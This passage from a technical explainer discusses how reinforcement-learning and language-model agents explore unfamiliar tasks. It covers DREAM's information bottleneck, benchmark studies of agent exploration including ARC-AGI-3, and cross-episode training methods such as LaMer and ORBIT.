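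Stoican and colleagues use what they call task reconstruction, in which the exploring policy learns to collect a small set of experience from which the agent can identify the task. Combined with their learned reward for adapting, this earned higher returns than existing meta-RL methods. Their released code trains the exploring policy and the encoder before the task policy. Poor exploitation therefore can't discourage exploration, but the exploring policy also gets no feedback from the task policy about which information the task policy will need.

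### Information the agent can't use

Suppose the signpost agent has a fifth action, W, which gives a reward of 0 and reveals the colour of a wall. The wall is equally likely to be white or green, whatever the rewards are. There are now four possible tasks, and the agent needs two bits to identify its task, but only the bit from the sign affects what it should do.

| Plan | Average total reward | Bits learned |
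|---|---|---|
| Always take C | 0.4H | 0 |
| Look at the wall, then take C | 0.4H − 0.4 | 1 |
| Read the sign, then act on it | H − 3 | 1 |
| Read the sign, look at the wall, then act | H − 4 | 2 |
| Pull A, then act on the result | H − 5 | 1 |
| Pull A, look at the wall, then act | H − 6 | 2 |

An agent that identifies everything earns at most H − 4, because it uses one step to learn about the wall when it could have earned 1. In a six-step trial, it earns at most 2, while an agent that reads only the sign earns 3 and one that never explores earns 2.4. The step spent on the wall therefore makes exploring worse than not exploring.

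A reward for information gain alone doesn't lead the agent to the best plan. On the first step, S, A, B and W each provide 1 bit, so they earn the same reward. This gives the agent no reason to choose the sign over A, although pulling A loses 2 more points on average. An agent with time for only one exploratory step may look at the wall and learn nothing useful. If the wall could have any of eight colours, W would provide 3 bits, and the agent would prefer it to the sign.

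MetaCURE's subtraction doesn't remove the wall's colour. Unlike noise, the colour stays the same throughout the trial and distinguishes one task from another, so only a predictor that knows the task can forecast it. MiLET might ignore the colour if its clusters grouped tasks by their rewards, but it forms the clusters by how well they predict experience, which includes the colour.

### Deciding what is worth finding out

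Liu and colleagues designed DREAM to answer this objection. It first learns which facts about a task affect the best behaviour, then rewards the exploring policy only for finding those facts.

During training, each task has a label, which can be an arbitrary number. An encoder network turns the label into a short list of numbers, z, and an exploitation policy chooses its actions from the current state and z. These two networks train together to maximise

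average return of the exploitation policy − λ × mutual information between z and the label

The second term is an information bottleneck, a penalty on all the information z contains about the task. Including a fact in z is worthwhile only if it raises the return by enough to make up for the penalty. In the extended signpost example, the encoder would map the four labels to only two values of z, one for each kind of reward. It would leave out the wall's colour, because including it would add to the penalty without raising the return.

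The exploring policy has a different objective. A decoder network, q, predicts z from the agent's experience, and each exploratory step earns

log q(z after the step) − log q(z before the step) − c

where q(z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the encoding of the true task, and c is a small cost per step. This is information gain about z instead of about the whole task. Reading the sign now earns 1 bit minus c, and looking at the wall loses c.

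Each policy can learn however badly the other performs, because the exploitation policy learns from the labels and the exploration policy learns from the decoder. After training, new tasks have no labels, so the agent explores, the decoder produces z from what the agent saw, and the exploitation policy uses z. To prepare the exploitation policy for this, DREAM trains it on the decoder's output in every other trial.

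In practice, Liu and colleagues use a simpler calculation. The encoder assigns each label a point and adds a little random noise. The bottleneck becomes a penalty on the point's squared distance from zero, which draws the points together unless the exploitation policy needs them to be separate. The decoder estimates the point from the agent's experience. At each step, the exploring policy is rewarded by the reduction in squared distance between the estimate and the true point, minus c.

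In the grid of buses, the 576 tasks formed 24 groups of points, one for each arrangement of the useful coloured buses. During exploration, the decoder's guess stayed near the average of the groups still possible, then moved to one of them once the agent had worked out all the coloured buses.

If λ is too high, the encoder discards information that the agent needs. In the signpost example, if each exploitation episode lasts M steps, knowing the task raises the return by 0.6M. With a penalty above about 0.6M per bit, the encoder would therefore discard the information on the sign as well as the wall's colour. Liu and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 1 and 3 and found near-optimal returns at 0.1 and 1 but not at 3.

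### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's objectives are consistent, meaning that an agent that fully optimises them earns as much in its exploitation episodes, on average, as an agent told the task. In the ideal version of the first objective, z must contain enough information for the exploitation policy to earn the highest possible return in every task. An exploration policy with enough time then collects the evidence the decoder needs to recover the same z, so the exploitation policy receives the same input it would have received from the task label. Neither rewards for predicting the dynamics nor posterior sampling offers this guarantee, even with unlimited training.

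The proof assumes that the networks can represent the functions they have to learn, and that the agent can reach every part of the environment repeatedly, whatever it has done before. The second assumption rules out a robot that can break the only jar. The exploring episode must also be long enough for the agent to find everything relevant. If results are noisy, no finite episode can identify the task with certainty, so the agent can only come close to the informed agent's return. The proof also leaves out the per-step penalty c. A penalty of more than 1 bit per step would make the signpost agent stop exploring before it read the sign.

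The length of the exploring episode matters because DREAM separates useful facts from useless ones but does not rank the useful ones by value. Suppose a second sign could raise the signpost agent's reward by 0.01 per step, and the encoder kept that fact too. Both signs would provide 1 bit, so an agent with time to read only one would have no reason to prefer the sign worth 0.6 per step. The value of information would distinguish them, but calculating it requires knowing how well the agent will exploit, and DREAM avoids relying on that early in training.

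### How DREAM performed

Each agent had one unscored episode for exploring and one scored episode. Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, training each method three times. They also calculated how well posterior sampling would do with a perfect belief and the best policy for every task. This idealised version of PEARL sets an upper limit on what better training could achieve without changing how the agent explores.

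In the grid of buses, the agent has 20 steps per episode and loses 0.1 on each step until it reaches the goal, which earns 1. The goal varies between episodes, so the agent benefits from knowing where all four coloured buses go. DREAM learned to ride three of them and infer the destination of the fourth. IMPORT and E-RL² never learned to explore, and VariBAD needed about three times as much training to match their returns.

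When Liu and colleagues removed the bottleneck, DREAM rode grey buses, ran out of time to investigate the coloured ones and earned much less. This happened because of how much information each ride provides. The first coloured bus an agent rides has four possible destinations, so it provides 2 bits. The second provides about 1.6 bits and the third 1 bit, while the first grey bus provides 2 bits. An agent with time for three rides gains more information about its task if it replaces the third coloured bus with a grey one, but it then can't be sure where two of the coloured buses go.

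A second version of the grid has no grey buses but includes a map that reveals every destination. DREAM learned to go to the map and then end the episode, though it sometimes also took an unnecessary bus ride. It did equally well without the bottleneck, as it did in the cooking and navigation tests, because these problems contain no irrelevant differences for the bottleneck to remove. Idealised posterior sampling did badly in both versions of the grid. It guesses a task and follows the best policy for that task, which rides only the bus that leads to the current goal, so it has no reason to read the map or try the other buses. Poor training can't explain this failure, since the calculation assumed perfect training.

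In the cooking test, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, which makes 64 tasks. A recipe names two ingredients and the order in which they must go into the pot. DREAM learned to check each fridge and then collect the right ingredients directly, and it was the only method to earn near-optimal returns. E-RL² checked the fridges only some of the time, and its returns were 3.8 times lower. IMPORT did even worse, because it could cook when it received the task label but not when it had to identify the task itself.

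DREAM also succeeded on the one cooking task that Liu and colleagues had held out of training. This shows that it could handle a new arrangement of ingredients, but the test was mild because every ingredient had appeared in every fridge during training.

The hardest test was the three-dimensional scene with a sign behind a barrier, which the agent saw only as images of 80 × 60 pixels. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The other trained agents avoided all the objects and earned close to 0 reward. Liu and colleagues designed these problems to require exploration that looks different from exploitation, which favours DREAM. The results are still good evidence that existing methods could fail at such exploration even when exploring lost the agent no reward.

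### The price of the reward

DREAM needs task labels in training, but they can be crude. For example, a company that trains robots in many kitchens could number the kitchens. When Liu and colleagues gave each task in the map test three different labels and picked one at random each time, the agent still reached the best possible return of 0.8. The agent must meet each label many times, because the exploitation policy has to learn what to do in that task before the encoding is useful. If every training task appeared only once, the agent would learn almost nothing from its label. MiLET avoids this requirement, but it separates useful facts from useless ones less reliably.

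DREAM's bottleneck also has to be trained on the rewards that will matter later. Grigsby and colleagues distinguish meta-RL that trains on tasks with known rewards from a form in which the agent encounters rewards only after it is deployed. In the second form, nobody knows during training whether the wall's colour will matter. A customer might later ask the robot to match the paint. An agent trained to learn everything about its task would be ready for that request, whereas DREAM would have learned to ignore the colour.

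DREAM makes a larger assumption, that reward lost during exploration doesn't count. Like First-Explore's, its exploring policy isn't penalized for the reward its actions lose, so it has no reason to choose the sign over A. The policy also explores in a four-step signpost trial, where reading the sign isn't worthwhile. DREAM's penalty c limits the number of exploratory steps, but it is the same for harmless and damaging steps.

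A designer could instead supplement the ordinary reward with a bonus for each useful bit. An agent that compared only the next step's payoffs would then choose the sign over A, and over C if the bonus exceeded 2.4. But the right bonus depends on how long the agent can use the answer. In a trial of H steps, the bit is worth 0.6 × (H − 1), which is 1.8 for four steps and 5.4 for ten. A fixed bonus of 3 would make the agent choose the sign even when only one step remained.

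A permanent bonus can therefore change which policy is best. In the signpost example with the wall, no constant bonus per bit can both start the agent exploring and leave it with the right policy. An untrained agent doesn't know how to use the sign, so it loses 2.4 by reading it instead of taking C, and the bonus must exceed 2.4 to encourage reading. Once the agent knows how to use the sign, it loses only 1 by looking at the wall, so a bonus that large will also make it look at the wall in every trial.

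A bonus that fades to zero during training, like HyperX's, avoids this because, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes, the final stage optimises task reward alone. In a ten-step signpost trial, the agent would stop looking at the wall once the bonus had gone but keep reading the sign. In a four-step trial, it would stop reading the sign too. But if the bonus disappears before the agent reliably acts on what it reads, it will again learn not to look.

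## Do language-model agents investigate an unfamiliar environment before acting?

The strongest language-model agents now investigate unfamiliar games well enough to finish most levels in fewer actions than a typical first-time human player. Smaller and older agents often stop investigating too soon, and some ignore useful information they find.

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the actions the model chooses, and adds the results to the text the model reads before its next choice. The facts hidden from the agent include what a tool does, where an object is, which rules apply, and what has to happen before an action will work. The agent rarely has an explicit list of possible tasks. Its prior comes from the text it was trained on, and its belief about the present task depends on what it has read since it started, so it loses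 part of that belief if the program deletes some of what it has read.

A broad prior is useful because unfamiliar environments often resemble familiar ones (most kitchens, for example, keep mugs in similar places), but it also lets an agent act on assumptions without checking them. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the language models of the time explored poorly even in simple bandit problems. Those models are now far out of date, and later studies use richer environments.

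### How much agents discover

In *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents discover when instructed only to explore. The agents acted through text in three simulated environments. ALFWorld is a household with objects to find and move, ScienceWorld is a house with equipment for simple experiments, and TextCraft is a crafting game with hidden recipes.

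For each environment, a program takes a list of checkpoints from the simulator's records: places the agent can visit, objects it can handle and actions that work there. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent discovers within 100 steps. An action counts only if the agent carries it out successfully, so the agent can't raise its coverage by guessing.

The exploring agent then writes a summary of what it found. A second agent, always the small model Qwen3-4B, reads the summary before attempting tasks in that environment. The table gives averages over the three environments. The last column compares the second agent's success rates with and without the summary.

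| Exploring agent | Coverage (%) | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 12.6 | −1.2 |

The small models often stopped long before their steps ran out. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B used 19 of its 100 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 used 62. Training on task reward alone made both Qwen models discover less. In one example, a task-trained model had 50 steps to explore a bedroom and declared itself finished on the first.

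These results show whether an agent can explore when told to, which is easier than deciding to explore while pursuing a goal. The exploring steps don't count against the second agent, so the 8.6 points are the benefit of exploring before accounting for the steps it takes. Some of that benefit may also come from Claude Opus 4.5 writing clearer summaries than the small models do.

### Why shallow exploration can hurt

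Summaries from every small model lowered the second agent's success rate. When Ye and colleagues limited exploration in ALFWorld to ten steps, even summaries from an agent trained to explore did more harm than good.

A Bayes-optimal agent can't expect to do worse when it is given extra information, because it could ignore it. The harm must therefore come from errors in the summary or from how the second agent uses it. Ye and colleagues attribute the harm to noisy or incomplete information.

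The bedroom example suggests how this happens. After stopping on the first step, the model still wrote a description of the environment. It listed general facts, such as that a robot can heat or clean some objects, but it had not observed what the drawers held or which commands worked. A reader can't easily tell such assumptions from findings. A short list of true findings may also mislead; for example, an agent that knows the contents of two drawers out of ten may waste time on those two.

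Coverage alone doesn't predict how much a model's summaries lower success. LLaMA3.1-8B had higher coverage than Qwen2.5-7B, but its summaries lowered success more. The small models differ by only a point or two, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Training agents to explore and to act

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues train one model both to explore and to complete tasks. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting point and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Task attempts are scored by success or failure, and exploring attempts, which have no task, are scored by coverage. Training uses five task attempts for every exploring attempt.

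The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rates in per cent. Here the model does its own exploring.

| Training | Acts immediately | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploring only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern. When it acted immediately, its success rate was 68.4% after training on tasks alone and 70.9% after training on both. Exploring first raised the success rate of the model trained on both to 73.1%.

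Exploring first helped only models trained to explore. But more than half of their improvement over task-only training, 3.3 of 5.6 points, appeared even without a separate exploration phase. Training to explore therefore also changed how the model behaved during tasks. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%.

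In another example, the task was to cool a mug and put it on a coffee machine. An agent with a detailed summary finished in seven steps. A task-trained agent with an empty summary failed after 100 steps, and it spent the last five repeating the command to cool the mug in the fridge. The command was correct, but the agent wasn't standing at the fridge. Task-trained agents also did much worse when Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an action required or added similar-looking objects. Training on both jobs reduced this drop in performance.

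The ratio of exploring attempts to task attempts in training affects how well the agent does the task. After training in ALFWorld with ten exploring attempts for every task attempt, Qwen3-4B succeeded 61% of the time when acting immediately, compared with 85% after training on tasks alone. Coverage is also a cruder reward than DREAM's because, once a program has removed irrelevant checkpoints from the list, the rest count equally, however much they help. To use it, a designer also needs access to the simulator's internal records, which a real office or website doesn't provide. Training across several attempts at the same task avoids that requirement by rewarding only the later success.

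### Finding the answer and ignoring it

Coverage measures what an agent has seen, but the agent may not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) distinguished seeing a solution from using it by planting complete solutions where agents would probably find them. They used three existing tests: Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs to fix) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps). In the first two, they put the solution in the agent's working folder as "solution.sh". In AppWorld, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution.

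The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning trained on command-line jobs. An agent "used" the solution if it opened or ran the solution or called the command.

| Test | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution (%) | Attempts in which it used the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 |
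| AppWorld | 91–100 | 0.3–6 |

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b saw the solution in 81% of attempts but used it in only 37%, or about 46% of the attempts in which it saw it. Searching more thoroughly would therefore help little, because at its current rate of use, even finding the solution every time would mean using it in only about 46% of attempts. It could reach 81% without finding the solution more often if it used it every time it saw it.

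Looking for information is also less worthwhile if the agent often fails to use it. In a ten-step signpost trial, an agent that acts on the sign only 46% of the time, and otherwise takes C, gains almost nothing by reading it.

Engländer and colleagues tested two other explanations, that the agents suspected a trap and that they were unable to use the solution. To test the first, another language model read the agents' written reasoning just after they saw the solution, and it found no case in which an agent gave this reason. In at least 94% of the cases where an agent ignored the solution, it either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it without planning to look at it. To test the second, the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file. It did so in 95% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. Prompting it to reflect on its observations when the file first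 appeared raised use from 37% to 53%.

More reasoning helped too. At its lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, compared with 46% at its highest. Extra tools had the opposite effect on SWE-Bench, where giving the model a file editor as well as a command line cut its use of the solution from 17% to 11%, although the model fixed slightly more bugs. Engländer and colleagues suggest that a model with a familiar tool follows the routine it learned for that tool.

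They also suspect that agents learn from examples in which nothing in the environment conflicts with the plan. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared and returned partway through a job, but none made agents use the solutions more. Training on a narrow set of jobs seems to make agents use the solutions even less. A model trained on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld jobs on its first attempt, against 35% for one trained on varied command-line jobs, but it used the planted solution less often and solved slightly fewer jobs when both were given ten attempts.

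A planted solution is an unusual clue, since an agent might reasonably choose not to use it because the user wants the work done, not copied. The agents rarely gave that reason, but written reasoning may not include everything that influences a choice. The results are better evidence that the agents pay too little attention to surprises than that they judge them poorly. All three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

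### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that Chollet (2026) introduced in March 2026, tests whether a player can both explore an environment and use what it learns. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press keys or click, but gets no instructions, stated goal or explanation of the controls. Each game has several levels that share rules and add new ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public.

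An agent has a modest number of rules to discover in each game. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an agent that wrote out the rules of all 25 public games and needed a median of ten rules per game. *Memento 3* (2026) treats the search for these rules as task inference. Each observation eliminates any set of rules that contradicts it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. This follows from Bayes' rule when the same action in the same state always has the same result.

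The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. As *Algebraic World Model* and *VISTA* (2026) explain, each completed level earns

(human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

and an unfinished level earns nothing. If people need 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 scores 64% and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The human figure already includes people's own experiments, so the agent loses points only if it needs more actions than they did. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, which rewards early exploration. Suppose a game has two levels, the second counts double, and people need 20 actions for each:

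- An agent takes 10 extra actions on level 1 to learn the rules, then matches people on level 2. It scores 81%.
- An agent clears level 1 in 20 actions by luck, then needs 40 on level 2 because it hasn't learned the rules. It scores 50%.

Only actions in the game count. The agent can reason, write programs and replay its records as much as it likes.

The best AI systems scored below 1% when the ARC-AGI-3 games appeared, while people could solve all of them. Two months later, ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the test, examined 160 recordings of two newer models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. They most often failed at using what they saw. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by the fourth step that one key turned a container, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions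 to copy the target picture.

In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the agent kept using that theory and never recovered. The models also misidentified games as familiar ones such as Breakout and wasted actions testing the wrong rules. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which a misleading prior makes each later action reinforce the wrong interpretation.

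Some of the early difficulty may have come from reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, with logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five.

Memory made a larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test in July. The test program discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent that forgets why it tried something has to work out again what the result meant. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's own tests, in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised old text instead of losing it. It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

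ARC Prize now reports scores from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only its own notes from one action to the next. In the other, a provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with standard scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the three newer models, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The GPT and Gemini models got their highest scores with adapters, and Claude Fable 5.2 probably did too.

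| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With an adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, though ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need more exploration than people. Astra kept notes on where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next, using a shorthand it invented for each game.

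This efficiency is in the number of actions taken, not in the computing used. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses. Not all recent models explore well, either. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3% in October.

An agent can do well without being specially trained to explore. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such agent, built on a freely available model. It tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions, then writes confirmed rules and rejected ideas to files it can reread. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition that limited hardware and barred internet access.

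These games are strong evidence that current agents can investigate efficiently, but their rules are fixed and their results predictable. The score also counts every action equally, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would choose a harmless way to learn something over a damaging one, as the signpost agent must when it chooses between the sign and A.

### Asking the user

An agent working for a user can also ask what the user wants. This is often the only way to find out, because the environment may contain no evidence of it. A clarifying question takes some of the user's time, but it is worthwhile if the answer is likely to prevent a larger loss.

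Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of reports, which could mean sorting them by date or by client. Answering a question takes the user two minutes, and undoing the wrong choice takes 30. If the agent's chance of guessing wrong is above 2/30, or about 7%, it should ask. If undoing the mistake takes only five minutes, the threshold rises to 40%, and an agent that is fairly sure should act and let the user correct it. If "tidy" could mean permanently deleting old reports, the agent should ask even if it has only a small doubt.

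The agent should also compare asking the user with other ways of finding out. The folder may already contain reports sorted by client, and asking about something the agent could easily look up wastes the user's time. But an agent that never asks may search the folder thoroughly and still not know which arrangement the user prefers.

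## Does training over several attempts teach language-model agents to explore?

Training over several attempts teaches small language models to do much better on their second and third tries. In one test, the improvement is too large to explain unless the agent learned hidden facts about its task from earlier attempts. In other tests, agents may only have become better at trying again, which can help even when nothing about the task is hidden.

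### Credit for a useful failure

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each attempt at a task as separate and makes the actions in attempts that score above average more likely. For example, an agent looking for a mug might open every drawer, find the mug on its last step and have no time to deliver it. The attempt scores zero, so training makes opening drawers less likely. The next attempt starts with an empty memory, so the agent can't use the mug's location to score higher.

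*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind RL² to this problem. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three episodes of the same task, all starting from the same state, and stops as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next episode. It reads this reflection and the record of its earlier episodes when it tries again.

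LaMer's return for an action in episode n is

reward from that action to the end of episode n + γ × reward in episode n + 1 + γ² × reward in episode n + 2 + …

where γ is a cross-episode discount between 0 and 1. (A second discount applies to steps within an episode.) An action in a failed episode therefore earns credit if a later episode succeeds. The reflection also earns credit from the reward in the next episode.

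γ determines how much reward the agent should give up to explore. Suppose a trial has at most two episodes and success is worth 1. An agent that plays for immediate success has a 30% chance in each episode and learns nothing from failing. An agent that investigates first always fails the first episode but has a 90% chance in the second. Their average returns are 0.3 + 0.21γ and 0.9γ.

| Cross-episode discount, γ | Play for success | Investigate first |
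|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

When γ is 0, as in ordinary training, investigating brings no reward. Training favours investigating when γ is above about 0.43. When γ is 1, the return is the chance of succeeding at some point in the trial, which is 51% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

### LaMer's results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with γ = 0.6. In Sokoban, the agent has to push two boxes onto targets in a 6 × 6 grid and can't pull them. In MineSweeper, it has to open every safe cell of a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines, using numbers that show how many mines are next to each opened cell. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

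LaMer and ordinary training both used 24 attempts per task, but LaMer grouped them into eight trials of three. LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary methods. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often an agent succeeded on its second attempt after failing its first.

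| Environment | Method | Success within 1 attempt (%) | Within 2 (%) | Within 3 (%) | Recovery on 2nd attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 3 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 17 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 6 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 40 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 5 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 52 |

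After three attempts, LaMer was ahead of GiGPO by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On the first attempt, LaMer was behind by 7.9 points on MineSweeper and 5.6 on WebShop, so a user who allows only one attempt would do better with GiGPO on those two tasks. An agent that gave up some early success to gather information would produce this pattern.

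LaMer kept its advantage over ordinary training on harder versions of two games, leading by about 10 points in Sokoban with the most boxes tested and by about 5 in MineSweeper with the most mines. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household job in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the jobs that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

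With a different model, Llama3.1-8B, LaMer raised success within three attempts on Sokoban from 6.3% to 20.3%. Most of that gain appeared on the first attempt, where success rose from 5.9% to 17.6%. The agent has no earlier attempts to draw on at that point, so the training here mostly made it a better player.

### How much could be better retrying?

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and its instructions include the rules, so it has no task to identify. LaMer's gain on Sokoban must come from something else, such as planning better after a failure or varying its attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts at a given task varied more than those of agents with ordinary training, though less than the untrained model's. Variety alone can raise the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

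The written reflections also seem to help with planning. In Sokoban, where the agent has nothing to discover, it solved 56.4% of boards within three attempts when it kept only its reflections, compared with 34.8% when it kept only the record of its moves. The difference was smaller on MineSweeper (11.0 points) and WebShop (3.5 points). The reflections contain no evidence that isn't in the record, so they must help the agent use the evidence it already has.

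The results for different values of γ also suggest that credit from later episodes does more than teach agents to gather information. Agents did best in MineSweeper with γ at about 0.9, as one would expect of a game in which early failures reveal hidden facts. But credit from later episodes also helped in Sokoban, where nothing is hidden and agents did best with γ at about 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues partly tested the retrying explanation by giving the GiGPO agent the same memory between attempts as LaMer. Its success rate within three attempts rose by 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on MineSweeper, but fell by 1.2 on WebShop. Memory without the matching training therefore explains less than a third of LaMer's lead. The rest depends on what LaMer learned in training, which could still be either exploring or retrying.

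The recovery rates give some reason to think that hidden facts matter. LaMer recovered from a first failure 40% of the time on MineSweeper and 52% on WebShop, but only 17% on Sokoban. A mine that ends the first episode is still there in the second, and a WebShop agent can remember which products it has ruled out. But the comparison is weak, because a Sokoban board that the agent fails to solve once may be too hard for it.

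### A less favourable rerun

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, reran LaMer with the same base model and got mixed results. They also tested their own method, PivoARL, in which the agent identifies its earliest mistake and restarts from the state just before it. The table shows success within three attempts.

| Environment | GiGPO (%) | LaMer (%) | PivoARL (%) |
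|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 48.4 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 89.8 | 98.4 | 100 |
| WebShop | 82.6 | 75.2 | 83.8 |
| ALFWorld | 89.8 | 86.7 | 94.5 |

In this rerun, LaMer beat GiGPO on two of the four environments and lost on the other two, including WebShop, where Jiang and colleagues had found a large gain. GiGPO improved by 14.7 points between its first and third WebShop attempts in the rerun, but by only 1.8 in the original experiment. LaMer's original lead on WebShop may therefore have depended on a GiGPO baseline that kept repeating the same failures.

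Guo and colleagues also criticise how LaMer assigns credit. If an agent makes a mistake and then succeeds on its next attempt, LaMer gives the mistake some of the credit for the success. PivoARL gives that credit only to the actions before the mistake. When Guo and colleagues removed this restriction, success on Minesweeper fell from 78.1% to 54.6%.

But a mistake can also give the agent information. In the signpost example, pulling A in task 2 loses 9 points and identifies the task. If there were no sign, and training withheld later credit from pulls that went wrong, the agent would learn to always take C. PivoARL also needs an environment that can be reset to an earlier state, which is usually impossible outside a simulator, in a real office for example.

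*ECHO* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that ask questions, by rewarding each question for what it reveals. By the end of training, its agent resolved 70.1% of episodes, while an agent that received credit only for whole episodes resolved far fewer and learned less from its questions. The method reintroduces a separate reward for information, which training on total reward was meant to make unnecessary.

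### ORBIT and the hidden code

A more convincing test uses games the agent wasn't trained on. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method called ORBIT to train models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. They then tested the models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

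Each trial has three episodes with the same hidden maze or code. Unlike LaMer's trials, these continue after a success, and the reward is the number of successful episodes. An agent that finds the code in the first episode can therefore earn a reward of three by repeating it in the next two. The agent has no separate reflection step, but its instructions tell it to use what it learned in earlier episodes.

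The table gives success in the third episode for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Maze (%) | Mastermind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 27 |
| Single episodes | 45 | 21 |
| ORBIT | 55 | 59 |

The Mastermind result is strong evidence that the agent learns the code from earlier episodes. Each code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible codes. The agent gets three guesses per episode. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place.

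A perfect player who forgets everything between episodes can find at most 47.5% of the codes. Its first guess is right for one code, and the feedback puts each of the others in one of eight groups. Two more guesses can find at most nine codes in any group, and three of the groups have only six, three and two codes. The limit is therefore 1 + 5 × 9 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 57 of the 120 codes. ORBIT's 59% over 256 games is well above this, so the agent must be using evidence from earlier episodes to identify the code.

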